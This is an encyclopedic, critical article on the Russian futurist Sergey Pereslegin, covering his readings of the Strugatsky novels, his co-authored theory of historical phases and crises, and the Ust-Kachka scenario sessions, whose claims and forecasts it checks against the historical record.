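# Sergey Pereslegin on the future, the technological singularity and artificial intelligence

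## Pereslegin's career and his reading of the Strugatsky brothers

Sergey Pereslegin (born 1954) is a Russian futurist, military historian and science fiction critic who trained as a physicist. He writes and lectures in Russian, and little of his work is available in English. He holds that history consists of long phases separated by crises, that industrial civilization has entered such a crisis, and that artificial intelligence challenges humanity as fundamentally as death does. Before he took up forecasting, he spent years explaining the fictional future in which the Soviet novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky set much of their work, and he kept some habits from those years.

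Details of his early life are thin. The unsigned *Pereslegin Biography*, a web page of uncertain origin, gives him a Leningrad birthplace, a degree in nuclear and particle physics from Leningrad State University and a period of teaching at a lyceum. In the 1990s he made his name as a critic of science fiction and an editor of military history, a field he approaches partly through wargames, replaying campaigns to see how else they could have gone. Professional forecasting came after that. His main books follow the same course:

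- *Око тайфуна* ("The Eye of the Typhoon", 1994): criticism of the last decade of Soviet science fiction.
- *Тихоокеанская премьера* ("Pacific Premiere", 2001): the opening campaigns of the Pacific war as a problem in strategy.
- *Самоучитель игры на мировой шахматной доске* ("Teach Yourself to Play on the World Chessboard", 2005): a primer in geopolitics.
- *Вторая мировая: война между реальностями* ("The Second World War: A War Between Realities", 2006): the war alongside the courses it did not take.
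- *Новые карты будущего* ("New Maps of the Future", 2009): his fullest book on forecasting.
- *Возвращение к звёздам* ("Return to the Stars", 2010): science fiction as a way of thinking about civilization.

The names of his posts vary between translations. Captions at RIA Mediabank, the photo archive of a Russian state news agency, describe him as head of research at the Sociosoft project and director of the Knowledge Management Center at the International Research and Development Institute of Management Problems. *Сплетённый мир* ("The Interwoven World"), a paper he co-wrote (Ageev, Gromov et al., 2023), calls the institute the International Research Institute for Advanced Systems in English. In Russian, the paper also lists the Institute for Economic Strategies (INES).

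The articles on INES's *Author page* for Pereslegin cover the ruble's exchange rate, Russian legislation, the limits of scientific thinking and the removal of failed commanders in wartime. In a 2021 article, he argues that Olympic success depends on material, demographic and cultural factors together with will, fighting spirit and patriotism. He says a state's capacity to wage war depends on the same mixture, so medals can measure it. This inference is hasty, because two outcomes can share causes but depend on them to very different degrees, and a sports budget large enough to win medals would not pay for an army. He often takes a record that is usually read as being about one subject and treats it as evidence about another, as he had already done at length with novels.

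### The Strugatskys' future

According to SF Encyclopedia's *Strugatski, Arkady and Boris*, Arkady Strugatsky (1925–1991) was a technical translator and editor who had studied English and Japanese, and Boris (1933–2012) was a computer mathematician at the Pulkovo observatory. Their first novel, *The Country of Crimson Clouds* (1959), sends a crew to Venus. Later books extend the same future into the twenty-second century, when a communist Earth, free of want, explores the galaxy. Readers call this setting the Noon Universe. It was very popular with Soviet readers. Taran (2011), in *Уходящая Атлантида братьев Стругацких* ("The Vanishing Atlantis of the Strugatsky Brothers"), recounts that the cosmonaut Georgy Grechko took one of the novels, *Hard to Be a God*, on his first space flight.

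The explorers find other human societies, poorer and crueller than their own, and some of them decide to help in secret. The Strugatskys call such an agent a "progressor", which their novel *Beetle in the Anthill* defines as a person from Earth whose activity aims to speed up the progress of backward humanoid civilizations (quoted in Dziuba, 2025). In *Hard to Be a God*, the agents are historians who live under cover in the feudal state of Arkanar and watch it murder its educated people. In *Beetle in the Anthill*, the investigator Maxim Kammerer hunts for Lev Abalkin, a progressor who has left his post on the planet Saraksh and is hiding on Earth. Kammerer's superior, Rudolf Sikorski, shoots Abalkin on a suspicion that nobody can confirm. In *The Waves Extinguish the Wind*, the novel that closes the Noon Universe cycle, humanity discovers that it is no longer the more advanced side. Some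 people on Earth prove to be Ludens, whom Moskalenko (2024), in *Isaac Asimov and the Strugatsky Brothers*, describes as superhumans representing a new step in evolution.

Critics mostly read these books as being about the Soviet Union. Gerhard (2018), in *Representation of History in the Brothers Strugatsky's Novel*, finds in *Hard to Be a God* a critique of Stalin's repression of the intelligentsia and a comment on its position in the 1960s. The scholarly article *Братья Стругацкие* ("The Strugatsky Brothers") describes the brothers as deeply sceptical of progressors, because interfering with a society's natural development often does more harm than good. Pereslegin sets the Soviet allegory aside. In prefaces he wrote for *Миры братьев Стругацких* ("Worlds of the Strugatsky Brothers"), a collected edition published by Terra Fantastica and AST in the 1990s, he treats the novels as historical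 fiction about events that took place and whose causes a historian can therefore look for.

### "Diamond Roads"

Pereslegin uses the method fully in his 1997 preface "Бриллиантовые дороги" ("Diamond Roads"). The preface opens Strugatsky and Strugatsky (2000), a volume containing the four stories set earliest in the invented world. Its narrator is a twenty-third-century historian who cites largely imaginary scholarship in numbered references. He scolds the Strugatskys for taking the victory of communism too much for granted, but praises their accuracy. For example, he reports that a bar most readers think of as scenery really existed, and that its owner published his memoirs in New York in 2043. He also attributes a novel about virtual reality to "Mel Gibson", a mistake a scholar might make three centuries later.

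In this chronology, a photon-powered ship reaches Venus in 1991. Readers in 1997 knew that this had not happened, but Pereslegin invents a twentieth century that could have produced such a ship instead of counting the date as a failed prediction. In his version, the Second World War ends in 1943 with two treaties, which leave a German-led European Union facing an Atlantic Pact across the oceans. Neither side can easily attack the other, so the rivalry moves into space. Moon landings follow in 1951, and in 1959 a nineteen-year-old American student lands on Mars in a rocket with a one-in-ten chance of success.

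The story is based on an idea he calls probabilistic history. The narrator explains that at certain critical points the distance between alternative lines of development shrinks to a minimum, and a society has to choose between them. Large structures bring a society to such a point, and individuals then decide which way it goes. The example is Nikolai Krayukhin, chief of the photon ship programme, whose willingness to take risks changes the course of the century. After the first ship is lost, he twice prevails alone against his colleagues, first to build a second ship to the same drawings and then to send it on its maiden flight to Venus, the hardest target available. A third of the crew die, but the success wins the Soviet side such prestige that Yugoslavia, France and Britain join it within five years.

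The longest argument in the preface concerns the progressors and is based on a quantity called the development index. Pereslegin calculates it by dividing the active life of a generation, about thirty years, by the time that science, art and politics need to change their paradigms. On twentieth-century Earth that time was about a decade, so each generation remade the world three times and the index was 3. The World Council, Earth's government, publishes dismal figures for two planets where progressors have been at work. Thirty years later Leonid Gorbovsky, a retired statesman and one of the Strugatskys' best-loved characters, sends the Council the figures for Earth itself. The right-hand column below follows from the definition.

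| Society and period | Development index | Years per change of paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, 1960s | 3.9 | 8 |
| Earth, after 2023 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Earth, 2052–2103 | 3.2 | 9 |
| Earth, about 2150 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Earth, early 2190s | 1.1 | 27 |
| Giganda, after fifty years of progressors | about 1 | 30 |
| Saraksh, after long control by Earth's security service | 0.27 | 111 |

Between the two sets of figures, Earth tries the opposite policy. Public anger over the first set leads it to close the progressors' institute and bring the agents home. Within twenty-five years the index falls by a factor of two and a half on Saraksh and of two on Giganda. A coup on Giganda leads to a massacre of about a million people, and a nuclear and biological war on Saraksh nearly destroys a second intelligent species there. The narrator calls this a verdict on non-intervention, but the planets could also have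 declined because they had become dependent on the agents' help, an explanation he mentions but does not pursue.

The progressors had found Giganda and Saraksh at roughly the technical level of Earth in the mid-twentieth century and expected them, with help, to develop as Earth had. Gorbovsky's figures cast doubt on this expectation. If Earth too sinks to Giganda's level, with no progressors interfering, then its own rapid rise was the exception, and the progressors had been judging other planets by an abnormal case. In 2234 the narrator's teacher, Lada Bromberg, concludes that Earth's path between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries was unique, and that Earth has lost that uniqueness for some internal reason.

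In "Diamond Roads", Gorbovsky's note prompts several theories. In one, the Ludens are holding humanity back to suppress a rival; in another, an alien civilization created the Ludens as an information weapon. Others blame enemy spies, an unseen supercivilization, or the progressors, who supposedly drain progress from Earth as they carry it to other worlds. The narrator calls all of this gibberish that he and his classmates came up with when they were fourteen. The appearance of superior beings is the central shock of *The Waves Extinguish the Wind*, but "Diamond Roads" treats blaming them as an evasion, because it lets people avoid asking what they did to themselves.

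His own answer is the frontier. Early communism, he argues, combined complete freedom to explore and take risks with a rigidly centralized, unfree administration, two things that do not normally go together. The challenge of space held them together and gave an outlet to the two or three per cent of people who are unhappy in any society, however pleasant, and who turn to crime or revolt in a closed one. Pereslegin borrows from the Soviet novelist Ivan Yefremov the idea that suffering never decreases in a closed society, and argues that the pioneers were an exception because their world was open. He also calls Krayukhin and his pilots progressors, though they worked without the support of a kindly Earth. He suggests that their descendants failed on Giganda because they tried to export the finished society and had forgotten how it came about.

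Pereslegin then uses two of the novels in the volume as case studies of closure. In *Interns* a director bullies the staff of a small observatory on Dione, a moon of Saturn. Pereslegin blames the conditions there rather than the man. The observatory has about ten people, no regular ships, specialists who can work nowhere else, and a director whose reference decides each career. Anyone would become a tyrant there, he argues. He adds a sequel in which the director regains power and the whole staff die. *Predatory Things of the Century* takes place in a rich seaside city, Barcelona in his reconstruction, where people lose themselves in a device that produces a private dream world. The Strugatskys' hero, Ivan Zhilin, sees it as a mortal threat. The narrator is less sure, because the device broke no law and gave misfits somewhere to go, which was better than putsches. In 2023 international police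 occupy Spain and end the experiment, and humanity commits itself to outward expansion alone. Earth's index starts to fall after that year. Pereslegin has a Leningrad psychologist hint five years later that communism had closed itself in by destroying the alternative.

Pereslegin made up the data, so none of this can be right or wrong as history. The index has a definition but no rule for deciding what counts as a change of paradigm, so its decimals add no real precision. He kept using the reasoning, however. In 2023, Ageev and colleagues, including Pereslegin, argued that earlier civilizations escaped their crises by spreading into new territory, that globalization has now used up the available territory on Earth, and that the way out therefore leads mainly into space. This is the frontier theory of "Diamond Roads" without its narrator. The preface applies the theory to a story whose author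 could adjust the facts to fit, whereas the 2023 argument has to be tested against real events.

### Audience, politics and "The Interwoven World"

Pereslegin now has an official audience as well as a literary one. At the state-backed symposium Inventing the Future, he appeared in a session on Russian futurology and cosmism, the Russian tradition of thought about humanity's destiny in space, and in another on space technology, where RIA Mediabank describes him as a leading Russian specialist in forecasting. He also writes for *Zavtra*, a nationalist newspaper. The author page Pereslegin, in *Блог* ("Blog"), listed 75 publications by the summer of 2026, thirteen of them from the previous two years. Most of the recent ones concern war and geopolitics. A piece from May 2025 sets out three scenarios for Ukraine's defeat, and one from June 2026 argues that Russia needs the complete demilitarization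 of Ukraine. He therefore forecasts the course of that war as a partisan. *Zavtra*'s nostalgia for Soviet power also contrasts with "Diamond Roads", whose narrator thought the Soviet regime of the late 1930s possibly crueller than German fascism.

Pereslegin sets out his views on AI most fully in the 2023 paper "The Interwoven World", subtitled "the Russian report to the Club of Rome". The Club is an international group of intellectuals whose first report, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), used computer models to warn that growth would run into environmental limits. In a 2021 article in the INES journal, Pereslegin wrote that "we live in a world designed by the Club of Rome" and complained that the Club had set out to restrict reality rather than enlarge it. The 2023 paper is partly a reply to the Club. He and five co-authors, including the economist Alexander Ageev and Vasily Gromov of the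 Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, presented it in February 2023 at a conference of the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics.

The report's status is less clear than its subtitle suggests. In the Russian abstract, Ageev and colleagues describe the paper as an overview of results that they presented as a report to the Club of Rome. In the English abstract, they call it "the latest Report to the Club of Rome". The label is their own, and it is unconfirmed whether the Club counts the work among its reports.

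Gromov, Pereslegin and colleagues then published a book, *Сплетенный мир* (2026), subtitled "the cat has turned over" and, like the paper, described as a report to the Club. The HSE catalogue gives St Petersburg as the place of publication, has a dash for the publisher, and includes the "AI super-challenge" among the keywords. The book has eleven authors, the six who wrote the paper and five others. One of the five is N. Yu. Yutanov; a Nikolai Yutanov compiled the Strugatsky edition for which Pereslegin wrote his prefaces. Because both works are co-written, no claim in either can be attributed to Pereslegin alone.

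## His theory of historical phases and the present crisis

In "Diamond Roads", Pereslegin traced an invented Earth's decline to its lost frontier. The theory that he and his co-authors apply to the real world keeps the frontier but begins with a definition of society. Ageev and colleagues call human society a sociosystem, meaning an ecosystem unlike any other, because it can turn information into other resources, above all food. Wolves live on the prey in their territory, whereas people who work out when a river floods can grow grain beside it. Four processes keep a sociosystem running:

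- cognition, which acquires information;
- education, which reproduces it in the next generation;
- management, which distributes it;
- production, which turns it into food and other resources.

The co-authors add that societies of this kind are closed and hierarchical, and that they arose as our species' response to the fear of violent death or starvation. They argue that the sociosystem is full of contradictions and always in some crisis because humans are subject to both biological and social evolution, and that it cannot develop sustainably over long periods. Most of this is definition, so evidence can neither support nor refute it. Their claim that such a society can cover at most half a continent is testable, but they cite only "empirical data" for it, and Australia is a single state that covers a whole continent.

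### The phases

Ageev and colleagues divide history by how people produce what they live on. A phase of development corresponds to an eon in geology, and Marx's socio-economic formations are smaller divisions within it. Ageev and colleagues also number the "technological orders", the families of techniques that dominate production at a given time.

| Phase | Production and its technologies | Humans and nature | Orders |
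|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of society | The four processes begin | Humans reach the top of their food pyramid | – |
| Archaic | Hunting and gathering; weapons that kill at a distance | Humans top every food pyramid they touch | I |
| Traditional | Crops, livestock and trade; metal tools; muscle, water and wind power | Humans reshape ecosystems for their own use | II, III |
| Industrial | Engines, factories, mechanical transport, artificial materials | Humans destroy and create ecosystems | IV, V |
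| Cognitive | AI, human-machine systems, robots, 3D printing, "smart" materials | Humans design ecosystems to specification | VI, VII |

Pereslegin's cognitive phase is a forecast, and the other boundaries between his phases are partly a matter of choice. *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase* (Dobrolyubov, 2019) also puts a cognitive phase last, but it divides history into only three phases: adaptive, structural and cognitive. The Neolithic and global transitions separate them. Steam engines and factories begin a new phase in Pereslegin's scheme but not in Dobrolyubov's. Both schemes can fit the same facts, so the facts alone cannot show that the world is now leaving an "industrial phase" in particular.

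It is also unclear how long the technological orders last. The Finnish blogger Siira links them to the economist Nikolai Kondratiev's cycles of 40 to 60 years in a sympathetic summary, *Sergei Pereslegin ja siirtymä suljettuun maailmaan* ("Sergei Pereslegin and the Transition to a Closed World"). In the 2023 numbering, however, two orders cover everything from the first factories to the internet, so each would last well over a century. In the abstract of his article *Technological Order VI*, Pereslegin says that dividing the past into stages of production belongs to the Marxist philosophy of history, but that using the stages to look ahead is politics, a struggle over markets that very probably means war.

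### The phase barrier

Ageev and colleagues describe a barrier between two phases, where the old ways of making a living disappear before people have created new ones. Their example is the end of the archaic phase. Hunting yields less and less, partly because the climate changes and partly because humans armed with bows have wrecked the ecosystems they hunt in. Famine begins, and only much later does farming become productive enough to feed a society. On this account, an invention arrives too late to save many people from the failure of the old economy.

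The example is plausible, though archaeologists have found long periods in which people both gathered wild food and tended crops, so the break was probably less clean than the word "barrier" suggests. The next transition fits worse, because the co-authors say that the crisis of the fourteenth century ended in the industrial phase, but four centuries separate the Black Death from the steam-powered factory. Farming did not fail in the meantime. The plague left more land for each survivor, wages rose, and British farms became more productive before the factories came. The evidence for a barrier is therefore one good case, from a period without written records, and the co-authors use it to predict what will happen to a world economy.

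### How a crisis unfolds

Ageev and colleagues believe that all social crises have a similar structure. Prosperity comes first, and trade spreads until a single economy covers the whole area its transport can reach, which is why they treat globalization as a sign of approaching crisis. Regions specialize and come to depend on safe routes for things they used to make themselves. National elites turn into an international one, and food, energy and means of production go into luxuries for a very small number of people.

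Then a crisis begins, such as a war, a political conflict, a breakdown of transport, a slump or a change in the climate, and an elite accustomed to stability does not take it seriously. Reserves, especially of food, soon run out, and after that the elite can no longer influence events. Revolts destroy what is left of law and social ties. Marginal groups take power, and people from the periphery displace the population of the core. The co-authors call this "ethnic degradation", a phrase that assumes the newcomers are inferior without showing it. Finally, society loses key technologies. Of the four processes, management and production suffer first, then cognition, and education last.

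The collapse takes from a few years to a few generations. A dark age follows, usually lasting 300 to 400 years. Recovery always begins when people expand beyond the limits of the earlier globalization. The Greeks founded colonies after the Bronze Age collapse, Europeans settled the west of their continent after the fall of Rome, and the great voyages of discovery followed the collapse of the fourteenth century.

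The Bronze Age collapse matches this description best, because palaces that had depended on long-distance trade burned and Greece lost writing for centuries. The fourteenth century matches it poorly. Europe lost perhaps a third of its people or more, but kept its main technologies and was printing books a hundred years later. The usual length of a dark age is also less certain than it looks. By the co-authors' dates, expansion came up to about 400 years after the Bronze Age collapse and between about 300 and 600 years after the ancient crisis, but only about 150 years after the Black Death. They allow for shorter cases, so no single short dark age can count against their theory.

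### The crisis dates

Ageev and colleagues list seven crises in the history of *Homo sapiens*. In the table, the gaps between crises are calculated from the dates they give, and the last column shows each crisis's outcome in their scheme.

| Crisis | Years ago | Years to the next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption of the Toba volcano | 73,500 | 60,800 | Population bottleneck |
| Mesolithic catastrophe | 12,700 | 7,700 | Traditional phase |
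| "Cambrian explosion of civilization" | 5,000 | 1,900 | States and writing |
| Bronze Age collapse | 3,100 | 1,500 | Traditional phase resumes |
| Ancient crisis | 1,600 | 900 | Traditional phase resumes |
| Fourteenth-century crisis | 700 | 700 | Industrial phase |
| Present crisis | 0 | – | Cognitive phase (forecast) |

They conclude that crises are becoming more frequent, occurring on average about every 30,000 years over the whole history of the species and every 1,000 years or less since civilization appeared. But the four gaps since civilization appeared average 1,250 years. The 30,000-year average means little, because it combines a first interval of more than 126,000 years with a last one of 700 years.

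The gaps shrink at every step. Four unequal gaps in random order would do so one time in 24, which looks like weak evidence for a trend. But two of the dates should not count. The event of 5,000 years ago was not a collapse, since the co-authors describe it as several Neolithic cultures acquiring classes, states and writing at almost the same time. The present crisis is what they are trying to establish. That leaves only the gaps of 1,500 and 900 years, and two unequal gaps in random order would shrink half the time.

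The choice of events matters just as much. About 4,200 years ago, the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia and the Old Kingdom in Egypt both broke up. Adding that crisis to the list makes the gaps 800, 1,100, 1,500, 900 and 700 years, and the steady acceleration disappears. The much longer gaps before civilization do not restore it, because any list of ancient disasters will have fewer entries for the earliest periods, since famines, unlike vast eruptions, do not leave traces that last 70,000 years.

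The Russian social theorist Rozov (2010) describes a stricter standard in *Раскрытие циклических механизмов* ("Uncovering Cyclical Mechanisms"). He explains that historians speak of cycles when a period in the life of one social whole, such as a city, an economy or a civilization, repeats itself at least twice. They show this by identifying similar phases or by measuring a variable such as prices. The co-authors compare phases, but their social whole changes each time, from the eastern Mediterranean to the whole Mediterranean, then to Europe and part of Asia, and now to the Earth. They also plot a civilization's level of development over time, defining it as a combination of the standard, quality and meaning of life, but the meaning of life has no unit of measurement. They mention a measurable alternative, the share of innovative industries in the economy, but report no figures for it.

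Ageev and colleagues are also inconsistent about which crises change the phase. In their introduction, they name the Mesolithic and ancient crises as the previous phase crises, but in the body of the paper they place the ancient crisis within the traditional phase and say that only the fourteenth-century crisis ended it. The introduction therefore includes a crisis that did not change the phase and omits the one that led to the industrial phase. Perhaps "phase crisis" means any crisis in which a phase might end. They concede that many crises lead only to a dark age, after which the old phase revives. Two of the four collapses they list since the end of the Ice Age produced a new phase, which gives little reason to expect a cognitive phase rather than a rebuilt industrial one.

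### The present crisis

Ageev and colleagues trace present troubles to three independent sources: the industrial phase is ending, scientific thinking has reached its limits, and the sociosystem no longer suits humanity. They treat the environment, the Club of Rome's main concern, as only background. They accept that humans are causing a mass extinction, but they blame the arrival of a reasoning species rather than industry, and date the extinction's start to the Upper Palaeolithic. They argue that such a process lasts hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than any civilization. Its length is a poor reason to set it aside, because a process that slow can still ruin harvests within a lifetime.

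They date the first signs of the phase crisis to 1967–73, a period bounded by two Arab–Israeli wars. Until then, civilization had pursued ever greater energy and power, with jet aircraft, space flight and the race to the Moon. Between the two wars, anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles began to displace tanks and aircraft in battle, astronauts landed on the Moon, and the first supersonic airliners flew. The energy crisis of 1973 followed. They say it ended ocean liners and supersonic passenger flight, and that an ecological outlook replaced the technological one. Personal computers, the internet and mobile phones later revived development in another form and brought the first elements of the cognitive phase.

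Something did change around 1970, but the account fits the events loosely. Jets had taken most of the liners' passengers before the oil shock, and Concorde began commercial service only in 1976 and flew until 2003. The largest omission is the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. It falls in the calm stretch between the two periods of turbulence, so the curve of world development does not track political stability very closely.

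The second period of turbulence begins in 2001, with the attacks on the World Trade Center and a crisis in the innovative industries. Ageev and colleagues associate it with rising tension in every region and a retreat from globalization into sanctions. That retreat began later. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and world trade grew faster than the world economy until the financial crisis of 2008. Siira reports that Pereslegin himself traces the move towards a closed world to 2008 and the conflicts of the 2010s, which fits the record better.

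The co-authors write that the world apparently passed the "point of no return" in 2020. Their curve breaks off there because the pandemic sharply reduced the quality of life, as governments suspended constitutional rights, supply chains broke, and tourism was practically destroyed. By 2024, international tourist arrivals had almost returned to their 2019 level, so at least one of these losses was reversible.

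In Siira's account, Pereslegin expects the crisis to last 20 to 22 years, ending around 2042, but warns that it could take nearly 200 years unless civilization finds new driving forces, such as great explorers, another Thomas Aquinas or another Joan of Arc. He also thinks a famine could kill four to five billion people, about half to three-fifths of humanity, because green energy policies and the culling of livestock reduce the supply of fertilizer. The famine corresponds to the exhausted reserves in his general scheme, and falling harvests and fertilizer output would be early signs of it. The range of dates is much less useful, since a world still in turmoil in 2100 would fit the forecast as well as one that had recovered by 2042.

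### The prediction of 2001

Ageev and colleagues cite one earlier prediction as a success that supports the hypothesis of a phase crisis. They write that the hypothesis dates from the spring of 2001 and came with a prediction that the crisis would open with the dot-com crisis and a sharp change in the character of terrorist war. They do not say who made the prediction.

The economic half came too late to be a forecast. The Nasdaq index, which tracks many American technology companies, peaked on 10 March 2000 and had lost about two-thirds of its value by early April 2001. The crash was already a year old that spring, although treating it as the start of something larger would still have been a prediction.

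The half about terrorism could be worth more, because the attacks of 11 September came only months later, but that depends on the original wording. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a warship in October 2000, so a general expectation of worse terrorism was reasonable at the time, whereas a forecast of mass killing inside the United States would have been remarkable. The co-authors don't quote the prediction, and none of the four works in their bibliography is by Pereslegin. No text of it from before the attacks has been found, though one may exist, so for now it is known only from a recollection published 22 years later.

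### The pandemic

Ageev and colleagues base their claims about COVID-19 on the idea that fear holds society together. They describe the "coronavirus hysteria" of 2020–21 as a vivid example of how fear can build new forms of social life, and they regard the crisis of those years as an early form of the sociosystem's breakdown. They also blame science, which they think has grown too large for any one person to piece together. They say that all the authorities' mistaken decisions relied on the conclusions of doctors and virologists, but the claim cannot be checked because they don't name any of these decisions.

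In the abstract of *The Limits That Choose Us* (2021), Pereslegin calls the pandemic an "infodemic", an epidemic of information, much of it false. Siira reports that Pereslegin sees it mainly as an information and psychological operation, and that he uses the term "medical fascism" for the use of medical justifications in place of democracy. In this account, the virus was a minor threat compared with earlier pandemics such as the Spanish flu and the Hong Kong flu, and the reaction mattered more because it showed that governments could cancel basic freedoms by a single decision without losing their legitimacy.

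The mortality figures contradict the claim that the virus was minor. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal years, or roughly one person in 500. This figure includes deaths that the pandemic caused indirectly, for example when hospitals were full. Because people were taking precautions, it does not show how many the virus would have killed without them. The Spanish flu was far deadlier, but the Hong Kong flu killed fewer people, with estimates usually running from one to four million. "Hysteria" implies fear out of proportion to its cause, but a disease on this scale was a sound reason for fear.

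The argument about freedoms is stronger. Governments had never before confined so many people at once, and historians can fairly ask what precedent this set. Siira also attributes to Pereslegin the view that the pandemic encouraged rule by permanent state of emergency. But most countries had lifted their restrictions by 2023, including China, whose rules had been among the strictest.

### Space as the way out

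Ageev and colleagues think the ocean floor could offer a way out of a crisis that covers the whole Earth, but that space is more likely to. They also expect expansion into space to move society from hierarchy and exploitation towards self-organization and fellowship.

They do not address a weakness in their comparison with earlier expansions. Greek colonists and European settlers went to places with air, water and soil, in ships or on carts that a modest economy could build, and could feed themselves soon after they arrived. A settlement on the Moon or Mars would depend for a long time on rockets, electronics and supplies from Earth, which only a large and highly specialized economy can provide. The co-authors say that a crisis breaks up that kind of economy and then destroys its key technologies. A society in a dark age could still have sent out a ship of colonists, but it could not launch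 a rocket, so expansion into space would have to begin before the collapse had gone far.

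## How he forecasts: two books, scenarios and wargames

Pereslegin uses scenarios and games to forecast events nearer than a new dark age, and he has written two books in this field. The title of his geopolitical primer, *Teach Yourself to Play on the World Chessboard* (2005), echoes *The Grand Chessboard* (1997), in which the American strategist Zbigniew Brzezinski described Eurasia as the board on which states compete for primacy. *New Maps of the Future* (2009) is subtitled "или Анти-Рэнд" ("or Anti-RAND"), a reference to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute whose analysts developed scenario writing and political wargames in the 1950s.

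In 2023 Pereslegin was still forecasting with something like a game board. In *Краткие тезисы стратегической сессии «Усть-Качка 2023»* ("Brief Theses of the Ust-Kachka 2023 Strategic Session"), Zolotarev, Pereslegin and Bylinkina (2023) divide the world into twelve geographical zones. They expect three to five of these to become separate "civilizations" after 2040, each with its own technologies, industry and way of life. The rest would become a periphery or "grey lands", supplying the civilizations with raw materials and skilled people on unequal terms.

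The authors judge a zone's strength by ten criteria taken from the geographer Nicholas Spykman, including territory, borders, minerals, technology, financial power and "national spirit". They don't assign weights to the criteria, so two analysts could use them to rank the same countries differently.

### Four kinds of thing to predict

"The Interwoven World" presents the theory behind the scenarios. Ageev and colleagues describe four ways of representing whatever a researcher studies, and each allows a different kind of forecast.

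| Kind | What defines it | Example | What a forecaster can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No will, aims or behaviour | A rigid body in mechanics | Calculate its one future |
| System | Aims to survive, grow and reproduce itself | The world in the Club of Rome's models | List a limited number of scenarios |
| Environment | Endless ways to vary | A physical field | Manage probabilities among endless, nearly identical scenarios |
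| Sphere | Hidden structure, and a changing number of ways to vary | A black hole | Expect sudden transitions |

The co-authors hold that an object needs no forecasting because its equations already give the answer, but this is too simple even for mechanics. A pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from it obeys exact equations, but a tiny error in measuring its starting position soon makes the calculated motion useless.

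In a system, only the choice of scenario is uncertain, because events within each scenario can go only one way. Forecasters therefore look for the moments of choice, as Pereslegin's narrator did in "Diamond Roads". An environment has so many of these moments that nobody can tell them apart, and people managing an environment can only make some outcomes more likely than others. Public opinion might be a social example of an environment.

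The co-authors say that a sphere has structure that nobody can observe, and that its parts can stay linked across long distances and periods of time. They compare it to protons and neutrons, which consist of quarks that nobody can isolate. The comparison weakens their claim, because physicists found good evidence for quarks in the late 1960s by firing electrons at protons. If a society has hidden structure, that structure should also leave traces that a forecaster can predict and look for.

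Ageev and colleagues argue that humanity has become too complex to treat as a system, and that models that treat the world as one usually miss qualitative changes. But their own tool for systems is a short list of scenarios, and in the same year Pereslegin co-edited a forecast for the world, Russia and its regions that relies on such a list.

### A session at Ust-Kachka

That forecast came from Ust-Kachka, a group named after a resort near Perm. *Strategic Expert Community of "Ust-Kachka" – 2022* (2023), an article in the INES journal, describes the group as founded in 2012 by representatives of four Soviet schools of analysis, with a format closest to "war games". Pereslegin had already used wargames on past campaigns. In a wargame, people play the opposing sides and try to win, so a plan has to work against an intelligent opponent.

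A session starts from a standpoint. In June 2023, thirty experts contributed to a session in Petrozavodsk on "Russia after the special military operation" ("special military operation" is the official Russian term for the war in Ukraine). The experts fill in a grid with rows for the world, the country and the region, and columns for politics, economics, society and technology. They also look for a "multitrend" that runs through all the columns.

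An idea stays in the forecast only if someone defends it. While preparing the 2023 session, several experts raised the possibility of a revolt by Germany's "aristocratic north" against its "financial south". Nobody defended it at the session, so Zolotarev and colleagues now consider it unlikely. This is a weak reason, because whether anyone defends an idea depends on who attends and what interests them.

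The next task is to find the branching points. Business planners often take two uncertain questions, give each two possible answers and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. In *Краткие материалы экспертного сообщества «Усть-Качка» за 2020-2022 гг* ("Brief Materials of the Ust-Kachka Expert Community for 2020–2022"), Zolotarev, Pereslegin and Bylinkina (2023) write that their group tries to construct a new, third scenario, so it calls a branching point a "trifurcation". They admit this works only sometimes. A finished forecast should identify what Russia can want from the future, what it must do no matter what, and the branching points at which it has to decide.

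The experts then turn the forecast into projects. One project from the 2023 session was a future for Russia called "Noon, 22nd Century", after the Strugatskys' book. Zolotarev (2023), an organizer of the sessions, breaks it down into a tree of goals in his slides *Кое-что про строительство Русской Цивилизации Севера* ("A Few Things about Building the Russian Civilization of the North"). Each goal has a named official, a budget and a numerical indicator. The official's result is the difference between the target and what would have happened anyway.

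Work of this kind has buyers in Russia. Monaghan (2021) writes in *How Russia Does Foresight* that thinking about the long-term future is a prominent part of official planning there. For the first seven years, state bodies commissioned Ust-Kachka's forecasts and used them to prepare budgets. Arms manufacturers commissioned three later ones, and the client in 2023 was a group of companies supplying the war. The 2023 forecast rules out the break-up of Russia even in its worst scenario, but this judgement would be more credible from a forecaster without such clients.

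### The 2018 session

The 2018 forecast shows how the three levels fit together. At the world level, the experts foresaw a struggle between the United States and China, with an "arc of instability" around China. The arc could run south, through the Indian Ocean, Pakistan and the line between Iran and Saudi Arabia into Africa, or north, along Russia's borders.

According to Zolotarev's slides, Russia could send the arc south only if it removed the "transnationals", the part of its elite with interests abroad, in the autumn of 2018 and stayed out of the "world scenario" in 2019. Otherwise there would be a sizeable war, which Russia might not win without a change of elite. For the region, the experts proposed a transport ring around the Caspian Sea and an alliance with Iran.

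A large war did begin in 2022, and the doubt about victory was well founded. Zolotarev and colleagues say it came on the northern arc because of Russia's part in the pandemic "infodemic". But Russia started the war by invading Ukraine, whereas in the forecast war spreads to Russia from a contest between two other powers. The arcs were also supposed to be alternatives, but in 2025 Pakistan fought India and Iran fought Israel, and both conflicts were on the southern arc.

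### Forecast and fact

The INES journal published the results of the 2018 session that year. The abstract, on INES's author page, credits the group's method with "a very high percentage of coincidences between forecast and fact". It gives no figure and attributes the praise to unnamed "leading Russian experts". The praise must also refer to earlier sessions, since nobody could yet have checked most of the 2018 forecasts.

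The only known check on accuracy is a slide on which Zolotarev compares the 2013 forecast with the events of 2014 and 2015. The table lists its main items, with a comment on each.

| Forecast of 2013 | Event beside it on the slide | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Oil below $80 a barrel by October 2014 | $80 in October, $45 in December | Brent crude fell below $80 in November and to about $45 in January |
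| A dollar at 50 rubles | 65 rubles | Right direction; the dollar cost about 32 rubles in 2013 |
| War | Crimea and eastern Ukraine | The slide names no place or combatants in the forecast |
| A world of several currencies | Cryptocurrency | A different development, already under way in 2013 |
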